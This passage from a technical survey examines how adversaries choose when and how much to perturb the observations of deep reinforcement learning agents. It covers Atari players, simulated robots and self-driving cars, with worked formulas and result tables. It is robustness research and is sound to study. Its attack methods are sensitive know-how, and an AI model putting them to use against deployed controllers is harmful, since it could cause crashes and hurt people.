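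Random actions sometimes repeat what the victim would have done anyway, while an attacker can aim for a specific wrong action. The measured harm is therefore probably less than a well-aimed perturbation would cause. But this doesn't make the rule useful, because the attacker needs the gap to rank the states correctly, and it ranked them poorly.

Qu and colleagues used a related rule in their attacks on a few frames. They perturbed a frame only if the uncertainty of the victim's policy was below a threshold. The usual measure is the entropy of the action probabilities:

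H(s_t) = −Σ_a π(a | s_t) ln π(a | s_t)

In the Pong example, entropy is 0.85 when the ball is close and 1.10, the maximum for three actions, when the ball is leaving. Entropy accounts for all the actions instead of only the best and the worst, but it also assumes that a confident victim is in an important state. Training can make a policy nearly deterministic even in states where the choice of action hardly matters, and both rules would then select those states for attack.

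Li, Pan and Cambria (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that threshold rules have trouble finding the right moments to attack because they leave out an attack's long-term effect. Grushin and colleagues' measurements support this. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, a single random action had very little effect unless the gap was above 5, but sixteen in a row noticeably hurt performance even at a gap of 1. In Pong, the APE-X agent sometimes lost a second point after the random actions had stopped. The harm from a mistake depends on what follows it, which an attacker can't tell from the gap at one step.

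### Victims with continuous actions

The gap rule only works when the agent chooses from a finite list of actions. A simulated robot instead chooses a force for each joint, and its policy is typically a normal distribution around a preferred force. This distribution has no least-preferred action, because the probability density keeps falling with distance from the mean. Measuring the gap in density doesn't help either, because the density falls towards zero and the height of the peak depends only on the standard deviation. Many policies use the same standard deviation in every state, so every step would look equally important. The value rule still works in principle if the attacker has an estimate of the victim's value function.

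Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, designed the Tentative Frame Attack for continuous control. The attack computes perturbations with a fixed method and, while the victim is acting, learns a separate strategy for choosing the steps at which to use them. They derive the attack from a theoretical framework for finding the best set of steps, and report that it did more damage than perturbing every step.

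An attacker can do more damage by attacking fewer steps, because a perturbation that changes the victim's action can accidentally help the victim, for example by correcting an earlier mistake. Suppose a fixed method lowers the return by 4 at one step, raises it by 1 at the next, and lowers it by 2 at a third. Attacking all three steps lowers the return by 5, while attacking only the first and third lowers it by 6.

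Attacking the best set of steps does at least as much damage as attacking every step, since every step is one of the possible sets. How much more damage it does depends on the perturbations. Qiaoben and colleagues' result therefore partly reflects the weakness of the fixed method, which must have been helping the victim at some steps. If the method never helped the victim, skipping steps would reduce the perturbation but not increase the damage. Unlike a threshold, the attack also needs training.

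### Scattered steps or a short run

All the rules so far can select steps scattered over the whole episode. Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that this is often unrealistic because the attacker must be able to interfere at arbitrary times. They add that such attacks need complex and slow computations. Their attack, SequΛ, perturbs only a small number of consecutive steps. They designed it using ideas from research on key steps and tested it on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

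Krish and Rahmati found that perturbing a few consecutive steps drastically reduced the robots' performance and was as effective as attacking non-consecutive steps. They also found that attacking scattered key steps sometimes failed to do enough damage.

A simple model shows how that can happen. Suppose that each attacked step pushes a robot 1 unit further off balance, that its controller halves any existing deviation at every step, and that the robot falls if the deviation reaches 1.8. The deviation d then changes as follows:

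d_{t+1} = d_t / 2 + 1 if the attacker perturbs step t, and d_t / 2 otherwise

Four attacks in a row take the deviation from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and the robot falls. If the attacker perturbs every second step, the deviation never exceeds 1.34, and with every fourth step it never exceeds 1.07, however long the attack lasts. With ε = 0.1 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the four consecutive attacks have an average perturbation of 0.0004. Attacking every second step raises the average to 0.05 but doesn't make the robot fall.

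The same mechanism could explain why perturbing every fourth frame did so little damage in *ARB4WM*. *ARB4WM* itself attributes this to clean frames letting the agent's internal state recover. It also attributes the greater damage from attacks on the first half of an episode to errors that persist in that state. The second claim is harder to establish from the scores, because an agent without memory could show the same pattern. A robot that falls early loses more reward than one that falls late, since more of the episode remains.

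In Pong, unlike in the robot model, a missed ball can't be recovered, so a single well-timed mistake can be enough. Whether an attacker should scatter the perturbations or concentrate them in a short run therefore depends on how quickly the victim can correct a mistake. None of the threshold rules takes this into account. But an attack on consecutive steps has a lower average perturbation than a scattered one only if it needs fewer steps to do the same damage. If both need the same number, as the comparable results for SequΛ may suggest, the advantage of attacking consecutive steps is that the attacker needs access to the observations only briefly.

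Lin and colleagues' second method, the enchanting attack, also perturbs consecutive steps, but does so to lead the victim to a particular state.

1. A neural network trained on video of the game predicts the future image that a given sequence of actions would lead to.
2. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted images are closest to the target, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats the process.
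3. The attacker perturbs the observation so that the victim takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. After the victim has acted, the attacker makes a new plan from the state it has actually reached.

In three of the five games, the victim reached targets less than 40 steps away in more than 70% of attempts. The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the predictions less accurate. Lin and colleagues generated the targets by taking random actions from a saved state, so the results measure how well an attacker can steer the victim but not how much reward the victim loses.

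### Fewer perturbations of the same size

If the attacker uses the full ε at each attacked step, the average perturbation is ε times the attack ratio. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, where the limit is 0.007 per step, attacking a quarter of the steps limits the average to 0.00175. Kos and Song's value rule lowers the average from 0.001 to about 0.0001, assuming that games attacked under this rule were about as long as those in which they perturbed every tenth frame. The largest single perturbation stays the same in both cases.

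Choosing steps by the gap can also make it harder to reduce the size of each perturbation. If the victim's Q-network is roughly linear near a state, the L∞ perturbation needed to make action a′ look as good as the preferred action a is about

[Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)] / ‖∇_s [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]‖₁

In the Pong example, the gap between the best and worst actions is 1.6 when the ball is close and 0.02 when it is moving away. If the L1 norm of the gradient is 400 in both states, the attacker needs a perturbation of 0.004 in the first and 0.00005 in the second. The gradient may well be larger when the ball is close, which would bring the two perturbations closer together. Otherwise, the steps with the largest gaps also need the largest perturbations, and an attacker limited to 0.001 could not make the victim choose its worst action when that action would lose the point.

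## Can an attacker learn when to attack?

With the threshold rules, an attacker decides whether to attack at a step from the victim network's outputs at that step. An attacker with more time to prepare can find out what a wrong action leads to, either by predicting the states that follow it or by attacking the victim many times and learning from the results. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried both approaches in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

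### Predicting the damage

Their critical point attack needs a model of the environment, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They trained it on about 20 million frames. At step t, the attack works as follows.

1. Predict the state M steps ahead, assuming that the victim plays undisturbed.
2. List the sequences of actions the victim could take over the next N steps, where N is at most M, and predict the state M steps ahead for each.
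3. Score each predicted state with a function D(s) that measures how much danger the victim is in.
4. If a sequence changes the score by more than a threshold Δ, perturb the next N observations so that the victim takes those actions. Otherwise, leave this step alone and start again at the next one.

The condition in the last step is

|D(s′_{t+M}) − D(s_{t+M})| > Δ

where s′ is the predicted state with the attack and s the predicted state without it. The attacker has to design D for each task. For TORCS, a car-racing simulator, Sun, Zhang and colleagues used the car's distance from the centre of the road. For Breakout, they multiplied the distance between the paddle and the ball by the probability that the ball would fall to the bottom.

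In TORCS, the attack tests 200 angles for a single wrong steering action and looks three steps ahead, because a bad turn takes a couple of steps to show its effect. If the car would be 0.1 from the centre without an attack and 0.95 with the worst steering angle, the score changes by 0.85. A threshold of about 0.82 worked best, and the one-step attack usually made the car crash or go out of control.

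The gap rule needs a finite list of actions, so Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared it with the critical point attack on a second driver, trained to choose from a few fixed steering angles. The gap rule attacked about 80 of the 400 steps in an episode to do the same damage as the critical point attack did by attacking one. It tended to pick straight stretches of road, where the driver earns the most reward and strongly prefers one action, while the critical point attack favoured steps near a corner, where the car is unstable. A strong preference for one action therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the car is in danger, which is the weakness that Grushin and colleagues found in the gap rule.

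Because the formula uses the absolute value, it also counts an improvement as damage. If the car is about to drift 0.9 from the centre and a perturbation would bring it back to the centre, the score changes by 0.9 and the attack goes ahead. This probably matters little for a good driver, who is rarely far from the centre. Dropping the absolute value would fix it.

### Training a second agent to attack

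The antagonist attack uses a second agent, the antagonist, instead of a danger function. The antagonist observes the state and produces a number p_t and a target action. If p_t is above 0.5 and the antagonist has attacks left, it perturbs the observation so that the victim takes the target action. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained separate antagonists with limits of one to five attacks. The table gives the number of attacked steps that each method needed to cause a large drop in return.

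| Environment | Critical point | Antagonist | Gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| TORCS | 1 | – | 80 |
| Inverted pendulum | – | 2 | – |
| Hopper | – | 1 | – |
| HalfCheetah | – | 5 | – |
| Walker2d | – | 3 | – |

The Atari attack counts are lower than they would be for a whole game. Sun, Zhang and colleagues describe the antagonist's three attacks as covering one "life cycle". The gap rule's six attacks in Pong were 9% of the steps, so the test lasted about 67 steps, while a full game can take thousands. A victim that loses 21–0 has to miss the ball 21 times. At two attacked steps per miss, that would take 42 attacked steps. Even so, attacking two steps in 67 is an attack ratio of only 3%.

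These results also don't give the average perturbation, because Sun, Zhang and colleagues reported how many steps they attacked but not how large the perturbations were. They computed the perturbations with the Carlini–Wagner method because it could reliably force the target action.

The antagonist has to ration its attacks without observing how many it has left. With three attacks left, it can reasonably try one in a doubtful position, but with only one left it should probably wait. Its policy depends only on the state of the game, so it has to treat the two cases alike.

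### The key-step problem

*Learning key steps to attack deep reinforcement learning agents* (Yu, Chen and Lin, 2023) separates the timing of an attack from the choice of perturbation. An existing method such as FGSM supplies a perturbation for any state, and the attacker only decides whether to use it. Otherwise, the problem is the one that Lin and colleagues posed and answered with the gap rule. The attacker tries to minimize the victim's return while attacking at most B steps.

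Yu and colleagues replace the limit with a price. Every attack costs λ, in the same units as the victim's reward, and the attacker tries to

minimize E[ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) + λ Σ_t b_t ]

where b_t is 1 at an attacked step and 0 at any other. With λ = 0.1 in Pong, an attack is worth making only if it lowers the final score by more than a tenth of a point. The attacker now faces a Markov decision process of its own:

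- The states are the same as the victim's.
- The actions are 1 (attack) and 0 (do nothing).
- The next state depends on the action the victim takes, as usual.
- The reward is −r(s_t, a_t) − λ b_t.

To the attacker, the victim is part of the environment, so the attacker can learn when to attack with any reinforcement learning algorithm and combine this with any method of computing perturbations. It does not need to count its attacks, because each one carries a penalty of λ regardless of how many came before.

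### A game in which both rules fail

Yu and colleagues built a small game to show that the gap rule and the value rule can miss the best steps to attack, even when the victim plays perfectly. The victim moves left or right three times and then receives a reward.

| First move | Second move | Reward if the third is left | Reward if the third is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1 | −1 |
| Left | Right | 0.99 | −1 |
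| Right | Left | 0 | −1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | −10 |

The discount factor is 0.9, and the victim has the correct Q-values. Without an attack, the victim goes left three times and receives a reward of 1. Each attack reverses one move, and the attacker may attack twice.

The victim's highest Q-value is 0.81 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and about 1 at the third, so the value rule attacks the last two steps. The gap between the two actions' Q-values is 0 at the first step, 0.009 at the second and about 2 at the third, so the gap rule attacks the same steps. Under either rule, the victim goes left, right and right, and receives −1. The best attacker reverses the first and third moves. The first attack sends the victim right, and the victim goes right again without being attacked because it expects to collect 1 from there. The second attack makes it receive −10 instead.

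The rules fail because the Q-values are calculated as if the victim will play undisturbed from the next step on. Both first moves then lead to a reward of 1, and the −10 has no effect because the victim would never choose it. An attacker limited to one attack can do no better than the rules, which attack the third step and reach −1. Attacking the first step helps only an attacker who can plan two attacks together. That step may also need the smallest perturbation, because the victim rates the two moves equally and a tiny change could alter its choice.

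Yu and colleagues also prove that neither rule can lower the return of a victim that already plays as badly as possible. No other attack can lower it either, so this result is not very informative about the rules.

### Does every budget have a price?

Yu and colleagues state that the two forms of the problem are equivalent: as long as the budget B restricts the attacker, some penalty λ leads to the same best attacks, and every penalty has a matching budget. But in their own three-move game, at least one budget has no matching penalty. The table shows the lowest return the attacker can reach with each number of attacks, and the total it minimizes at three penalties.

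| Attacks | Lowest return | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 5.5 | Total at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 2 | −10 | −8 | 1 | 10 |

Attacking twice is best when λ is below 5.5, and not attacking is best when it is above 5.5. Attacking once is better than not attacking only if λ is below 2, and better than attacking twice only if λ is above 9, so no value of λ makes a single attack the best choice. But with a budget of one attack, the best choice is to attack the third step. Yu and colleagues' experiment on this game fits the calculation. They trained attackers with λ set to 10, 1 and 0.1. The attacker with λ = 10 never attacked, and the other two learned the best pair of attacks.

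Adjusting the penalty per attack can make any given number of attacks the best choice only if each additional attack does less damage than the one before. In this game the first attack lowers the return by 2 and the second by a further 9, so no penalty makes exactly one attack the best choice. The same problem would arise with a robot that falls only after four pushes in a row, because one, two or three pushes would incur the penalty and achieve nothing.

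The proof avoids the difficulty by changing the problem to limit the expected number of attacks, instead of the number in each episode, and to let the attacker choose at random. The expected return and the expected number of attacks both depend linearly on how often the attacker makes each choice in each state. The problem is therefore a linear program, and a standard theorem about linear programs guarantees that a suitable penalty per attack exists.

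In the three-move game, an attacker with an expected budget of one could toss a coin before the first move, then make both attacks on heads and none on tails. It attacks once on average and reaches an expected return of −4.5, much lower than the −1 it can reach with exactly one attack. The corresponding penalty per attack is 5.5, but at that penalty the coin toss is no better than always attacking twice or never attacking. An attacker trained with DQN normally makes the same choice whenever it is in the same state, so it would learn either to always attack twice or to never attack.

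The exchange is therefore reliable in one direction. The best attacker at a given price is also the best among all attackers that make no more attacks on average. An attacker with a strict budget has to try several prices and count the attacks that result, and may find that no price gives the right number. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the price for a given budget is difficult. They suggest starting near

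λ = (normal return − lowest possible return) / steps per episode

With this penalty for each perturbed step, an attacker who perturbs every step and reduces the return to its minimum scores the same as one who never attacks. An attacker who does the same damage by perturbing fewer steps scores higher. The penalty is (18.4 + 21) / 2,499, or about 0.016, for the Pong agent, and 7.3 for the shooting game Riverraid, where scores are in the thousands.

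### Results on Atari games

Yu and colleagues attacked DQN agents that other researchers had trained. They used FGSM with an L∞ limit of 0.01 and perturbed only the newest of the four images the victim receives. The attacker was also a DQN agent, and in the main comparison it trained for 200 million frames, as many as the victim. Yu and colleagues then adjusted the thresholds of the two rules to match the learned attacker's attack ratio, and also attacked the same share of steps at random. Each return below is an average over ten games.

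| Game | Attack ratio | No attack | Random steps | Value rule | Gap rule | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.9% | 18.4 | 15.4 | 15.7 | −11.4 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 10.3% | 1,063 | 1,292 | 1,018 | 398 | 103.5 |
| Seaquest | 13.5% | 1,280 | 978 | 662 | 746 | 362 |
| Riverraid | 17.9% | 12,912 | 8,981 | 7,014 | 3,495 | 446 |

The learned attacker did the most damage in every game. In Pong, it forced the lowest possible score with an average perturbation of at most 0.00039. Ten episodes of each game are enough to rule out chance in most of these comparisons. In Riverraid, for example, the gap rule's average has a standard error of about 570 and differs from learned timing's by 3,049. The evidence is weakest in Seaquest, where learned timing and the value rule differ by about 2.4 standard errors. But the ten episodes don't show how much the results would change if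 Yu and colleagues trained the attacker again.

The random attacks provide the comparison that was missing from Lin and colleagues' experiments. In Pong, the gap rule lowered the score by 30 points and random timing by only 3, so the rule does find steps where attacks do more damage. The value rule did no better than random timing in Pong, although it had been very effective there in earlier experiments. Kos and Song, who ran those experiments, chose their threshold for the A3C agent they attacked, and the rule may not carry over to a DQN agent.

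Training time made a large difference. Attackers trained for only 10 million frames, with the same penalties for attacking, perturbed 5.3% of the steps in Pong, 26.0% in Space Invaders, 21.8% in Seaquest and 27.8% in Riverraid. The victim's return was higher in all four games than against the fully trained attackers. In Riverraid, the simple rules beat these briefly trained attackers at attack ratios below about 20%. Too little training explains this better than Yu and colleagues' suggestion that strategy matters less when the budget is small, at least for budgets near 17.9%. The fully trained attacker easily beat both rules at that ratio.

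In the tests with briefly trained attackers, lower penalties per attack generally led to more attacks, as the theory predicts. The number of attacks sometimes jumped. In Pong, the attacker never attacked at a penalty of 1, but at 0.1 it attacked in 5.3% of the steps and lowered the score to −20.5. The tested penalties were a factor of ten apart, so values in between might have produced intermediate attack ratios. More attacks didn't always do more damage. When the penalty in Riverraid fell from 1 to 0.001, the attack ratio rose from 35% to 92%, but the victim's average return also rose, from 407 to 616.

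In Pong and Space Invaders, the learned attacker chose steps with a wide range of Q-values and probability gaps, not only the steps where these were largest, so it was not simply imitating the rules. This makes its choices harder to explain, and makes it harder for a defender to guess which observations need protection.

### Attacks without the victim's gradients

In the black-box tests, Yu and colleagues computed the perturbations on a substitute agent with the same architecture as the victim but a different random initialization. They trained these attackers for only 10 million frames. In Pong, learned timing still worked better than the timing rules, lowering the score to −17.2 with an attack ratio of 3.1%. With a higher penalty for each attack, the attacker perturbed only about 0.1% of the steps, or two or three per game, and the score fell from 18.4 to 14.7. In the other games, no method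 was clearly better than attacking at random.

Yu and colleagues conclude that key steps do not transfer easily between agents, even if perturbations do. Their results support a simpler explanation, which they also mention. Many of the perturbations failed to change the victim's action, so their timing made no difference. In Seaquest, perturbing 47% of the steps lowered the return only from 1,280 to 978, while white-box perturbations at 40% of the steps had lowered it to 84.

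The attacker also learned when to attack by interacting with its victim, so it never had to transfer that timing to another agent. A direct test of transfer would be to train the timing on one agent and use it against another, with the perturbations computed on the second agent's own network.

An attacker without access to the victim's parameters also needs to play many practice games against the victim and see the rewards. Even after training, the attacker has to examine every observation. Schott and colleagues estimate that running a timing method takes one pass through a network at every step, plus the computation of a perturbation at each attacked step. They describe a less demanding alternative, the Weighted Majority Algorithm, which uses a few warm-up episodes to gather statistics on which periods are most sensitive, then updates those statistics during the attack.

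### Keeping count of the remaining attacks

A strict limit on the number of attacks is easier to meet if the attacker can observe how many it has left. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, added this number to the observations of an attacker that works much like Sun, Zhang and colleagues' antagonist. The attacker also observes the action the victim is about to take. Its reward is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues decided against using the negative of the victim's reward because the victim earns reward for driving fast, so the attacker might learn to slow the car down instead of crashing it.

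The attack was tested on four driving agents trained with different algorithms. The agents had to turn left across traffic in a simulator, in episodes of at most 30 steps. The table shows the results with FGSM perturbations, averaged over 100 episodes.

| Driver | Collisions, no attack | Attack at every step: attacks | Collisions | Learned timing: attacks | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 17.4 | 98% | 2.5 | 96% |
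| SAC | 0% | 20.1 | 94% | 2.7 | 88% |
| TD3 | 20% | 17.4 | 100% | 2.0 | 94% |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 16.7 | 100% | 2.8 | 94% |

An attacker that learned when to attack needed six to nine times fewer attacks and caused almost as many collisions. Fan and colleagues put the attack ratio at about 10%, based on three attacks in 30 steps. But a collision ends the episode, and episodes attacked at every step lasted only 17 to 20 steps, so the true ratio is probably closer to 15%. They describe the attack as black-box, but it is not fully so, because FGSM needs the gradients of the victim or of a substitute.

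The attacker seldom used all the attacks it was allowed. When Fan and colleagues raised the limit from 5 to 10 attacks against the FNI-RL driver, the average number used stayed between 2.6 and 3.6. Their training method may contribute to this, because they end each training episode as soon as the attacker uses its last attack. This saves time but excludes any collision that happens a few steps later, so the attacker can get more reward by keeping one attack in reserve. The effect does little harm when the limit is high, but it could distort the timing if the attacker had only one or two attacks.

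*Sharpening the Spear* (2025) also describes attacks on driving agents with a limit per episode, and argues that discounting the attacker's reward encourages it to succeed in as few steps as possible. But discounting favours an early collision, even if it takes more attacks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 10 after ten attacks in a row is worth 0.90, while a crash at step 20 from a single attack is worth 0.82.

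*STA* (2026) extends learned timing to cars with several kinds of sensor. Its attacker decides when to attack and which sensor to target, then replaces that sensor's reading with one from a stored history. Training uses the same shortcut of ending episodes once the budget runs out. The perturbation is larger when the scene has changed more since the old reading. It is close to zero if nothing is moving and can be large in fast traffic, so the number of attacks is an especially poor guide to the average perturbation.

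### Combining learned predictions with rules

Like the critical point attack, some recent methods learn to predict the damage but use a simple rule to choose which steps to attack. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks teams of agents. A Transformer, a type of network suited to sequences, predicts how much the team's Q-value would fall if an attack started at each of the next 20 steps. The attacker then picks a starting step at random, favouring those with the largest predicted falls. Because each prediction covers a run of attacked steps, it can include damage that occurs only when several steps are attacked together.

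*ANNIE* (2025) targets robots that follow instructions. It uses a network to predict how strong the attack should be at each moment. When the prediction is above a threshold, which mostly happens early in a movement, the attacker perturbs frames more often. As the robot nears the end of the movement, the attacker skips most frames. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a search for critical states with a language model that designs the attacker's rewards.

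### How close are learned attacks to the minimum?

The number of attacks a trained attacker needs is only an upper limit on the minimum number needed. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) also prove a lower limit, for an attacker who jams the connection between a controller and a machine, which then keeps repeating the last command it received. The attacker doesn't change observations, so the attack is measured by jamming time instead of perturbation. As in Yu and colleagues' method, the attacker is a DQN agent that is penalized for jamming, and Haroon and colleagues varied the penalty to trade jamming time against damage.

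They compared it with a periodic jammer and with a greedy one that jams whenever a one-step prediction shows the machine becoming less stable. The table gives the average jamming time before a crash, in seconds, for four of the twelve controllers they tested. LQR is a standard method from control theory, and the sparse controllers had learned to send commands only when necessary.

| Machine and controller | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
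|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 1.40 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| CartPole, sparse | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Quadrotor, LQR | 1.99 | 2.07 | 0.76 |
| Quadrotor, sparse | 0.60 | 1.56 | 1.07 |

The learned attacker caused a crash in every episode against all twelve controllers. The other two attackers were less reliable, and the periodic jammer succeeded in only 3% of episodes against the pendulum with LQR. But the learned attacker was not always the most efficient. It only matched the greedy jammer on the pendulum, and it needed more time than the periodic jammer against two of the quadrotor's sparse controllers. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to an extra reward for whenever the machine became less stable, which encouraged the attacker to jam near the balance point, where jamming achieved little. The results in those two cases also varied widely between training runs. The case in the table averaged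 1.07 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.87 over three runs, which is a reason for caution about learned attacks tested with a single run.

For the lower limit, let V measure how far the machine is from balance, and suppose that one jammed time step can multiply V by at most G². To push the machine from V_0 to the point of no return, V_crit, the attacker then has to jam at least

ln(V_crit / V_0) / (2 ln G)

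steps, however it spaces them. With the LQR controller, this gives 9 steps for the pendulum, 3 for CartPole and 5 for the quadrotor, while the learned attacker used about 23, 22 and 19. The proof applies to a linear approximation of each machine and assumes that every jammed step does the greatest possible harm. Much of the difference probably comes from that pessimistic assumption, but the learned attacks could still be some way from the minimum.

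## How small can the perturbation of a single state be?

Even when an attacker perturbs only a few steps, the average perturbation depends on how large each perturbation is. Yu and colleagues' attacker learned when to attack, but it always used FGSM with the largest perturbation allowed, whether or not a smaller one would have worked. For a victim that always takes its top-rated action, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the action is the decision margin.

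### Deriving the decision margin

Suppose the victim prefers action a in state s and the attacker wants it to choose a′. After a perturbation δ, the gap between the two Q-values is

gap(δ) = Q(s + δ, a) − Q(s + δ, a′)

and a′ overtakes a once the gap falls below zero. If the Q-network is roughly linear near s, then

gap(δ) ≈ gap(0) + g · δ

where g is the gradient of the gap with respect to the state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g · δ can't be lower than −‖g‖₂ ‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that value when δ points in the opposite direction to g. The victim therefore switches only if

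‖δ‖₂ > gap(0) / ‖g‖₂

With a gap of 0.3 and a gradient norm of 6, a perturbation of just over 0.05 is enough to change the victim's action. A fixed ε of 0.1 would push the gap down to −0.3, but the victim takes the same action at −0.3 as at −0.001, so about half of the perturbation is wasted.

The norm used to measure the perturbation determines which norm of the gradient to divide by. The L∞ margin is the gap divided by the gradient's L1 norm, and the L1 margin is the gap divided by the gradient's largest absolute coordinate. For the gradient (4, 4, 2, 0), whose L2 norm is 6, the table shows the smallest perturbation in each norm that closes a gap of 0.3.

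| Norm minimized | Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.033, −0.033, −0.017, 0) | 3 | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| L∞ | (−0.03, −0.03, −0.03, 0) | 3 | 0.090 | 0.052 | 0.030 |
| L1 | (−0.075, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

If the victim has more than two actions, the decision margin is the smallest ratio of gap to gradient norm among the alternatives. The action with the smallest gap may not be the easiest to reach. In the earlier Pong example, the Q-values were 0.7 for down, −0.6 for stay and −0.9 for up. If the gradient norm is 10 for the gap between down and stay, and 20 for the gap between down and up, the attacker needs a perturbation of 0.13 to make the paddle stay but only 0.08 to make it go up, the worse action for the victim.

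The formula also shows which steps are the cheapest to attack. If the Q-values are accurate, the gap is the expected loss from switching actions once, so the loss per unit of perturbation is

gap / (gap / ‖g‖₂) = ‖g‖₂

The gap cancels out when the damage is divided by the perturbation, leaving only the gradient norm. Suppose one state has a gap of 1.6 and a gradient norm of 8, and another has a gap of 0.4 and a gradient norm of 10. Changing the action takes a perturbation of 0.2 in the first state and 0.04 in the second. Attacking five states like the second also takes a total perturbation of 0.2, but does damage of 2 instead of 1.6. An attacker who wants a low average perturbation should therefore prefer states where the gap is sensitive to the observation, while one who may attack only a few steps should prefer states where the gap is large.

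### Searching for the smallest perturbation

Neural networks are not exactly linear, so the formula gives only an estimate. Minimum-norm attacks improve on this estimate by searching. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2015 for image classifiers, applies the formula repeatedly. It would work as follows against a DQN agent.

1. Compute the gap and its gradient for every alternative action.
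2. Find the action with the smallest ratio of gap to gradient norm.
3. Add the perturbation that would close this gap if the network were linear.
4. Stop if the victim's action has changed. Otherwise, repeat from the perturbed state.

Suppose the gap along the best direction is 0.3 − 6x + 20x², where x is the length of the perturbation. The linear estimate of the length needed to close the gap is 0.3/6 = 0.05, but a gap of 0.05 remains at that length. The gradient there is −4, so DeepFool adds 0.05/4 = 0.0125 to the length. The gap at 0.0625 is only 0.003, and another step brings the length to 0.0634, where the gap closes. DeepFool also lengthens the perturbation slightly, typically by 2%, to make sure it crosses the boundary.

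The method that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 turns the search into a single minimization:

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · max( gap(δ), 0 )

The first term favours small perturbations, the second penalizes any perturbation that leaves the victim's action unchanged, and the constant c sets the balance between them. In the linear example, the gap is 0.3 − 6x. When c is below 1/60, the best length is 3c, which is too short to change the action. For any larger c, the best length is 0.05, exactly at the boundary. The attacker doesn't know the right c in advance, so the attacker tries several values, usually by binary search, and keeps the smallest perturbation that worked.

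Both methods find a perturbation that changes the action, so the decision margin is at most the size of that perturbation. A smaller one may exist in a direction they did not search. The Carlini–Wagner method usually finds smaller perturbations than DeepFool, but it needs far more computation, and with 1,000 steps it is too slow for a live game of Pong.

It takes less computation to compute one FGSM or PGD perturbation and then shorten it. The attacker tries half the length, then a quarter if the action still changes or three quarters if it doesn't, and so on. Five trials narrow the required length to a range 1/32 of the original length, and each trial needs only one pass through the victim's network. This doesn't find the best direction, but it avoids most of the unnecessary perturbation caused by a fixed ε.

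### Why continuous actions have no margin

When a robot chooses a force for each joint, even a tiny perturbation changes the force a little, so the perturbation has no boundary to cross before it takes effect. Suppose a perturbation of size x changes the force by 2x, and an error of size e in the force lowers the return by 10e². The damage to the return is then 40x². A perturbation of 0.1 does damage of 0.4, one of 0.05 does 0.1, and one of 0.01 does 0.004. Because the damage shrinks steadily with the perturbation, "the smallest perturbation that works" is undefined until the attacker decides how much damage is enough.

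The same applies to victims that choose among discrete actions at random, as an A3C agent often does. A perturbation makes the wrong action more likely without guaranteeing it. An episode can still have a threshold, since a robot either falls or doesn't, but that threshold can't be determined from any single action.

### Putting a price on the perturbation

The attacker can weigh damage against perturbation at every step instead of looking for a margin. Kumar, Levine and Feizi built such an attack in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* to test agents that have a certificate. It targets a DDPG agent playing Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In their version, the agent earns 1 if the car reaches the top within 999 steps and 0 otherwise.

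DDPG trains a policy network π, which chooses the acceleration, and a Q-network, which rates it. At each step, the attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

minimize Q( s_t, π(s_t + δ_t) ) + λ‖δ_t‖₂²

The first term is the value of the victim's next action in the true state, as estimated by the victim's own Q-network. The second is a penalty on the size of the perturbation. If a perturbation of size x lowers the estimated value by g_t x, the attacker minimizes −g_t x + λx², and the best size is

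x_t = g_t / (2λ)

A step that is twice as sensitive receives twice the perturbation, as under the proportional rule for an L2 episode budget. In the earlier example with four steps, a penalty of λ = 2.35 gives the same sizes as the rule and uses exactly the whole budget. Unlike the rule, the penalty lets the attacker choose each perturbation without knowing how sensitive later steps will be, but the attacker needs a suitable λ.

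The squared penalty isn't ideal for reducing the average perturbation, because it barely penalizes small perturbations. In the example, the two least sensitive steps still receive 0.21 each. With the unsquared penalty λ‖δ_t‖, the attacker would leave a step alone if its sensitivity was below λ and apply the largest permitted perturbation if it was above. This would concentrate the perturbation on the few steps where it does the most damage per unit.

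Kumar, Levine and Feizi give the attacker an L2 budget B for the whole episode. After each perturbation, the remaining budget is √(B² − ‖δ_t‖₂²). The attacker takes 100 gradient steps per observation and may change each observation only once, when it first arrives. The victim acts on its last five observations, so an altered observation influences five decisions. The attacker therefore keeps two histories, a true one for estimating Q-values and an altered one for predicting what the victim will do. However, the attack's formula counts only the damage to the first of the five decisions.

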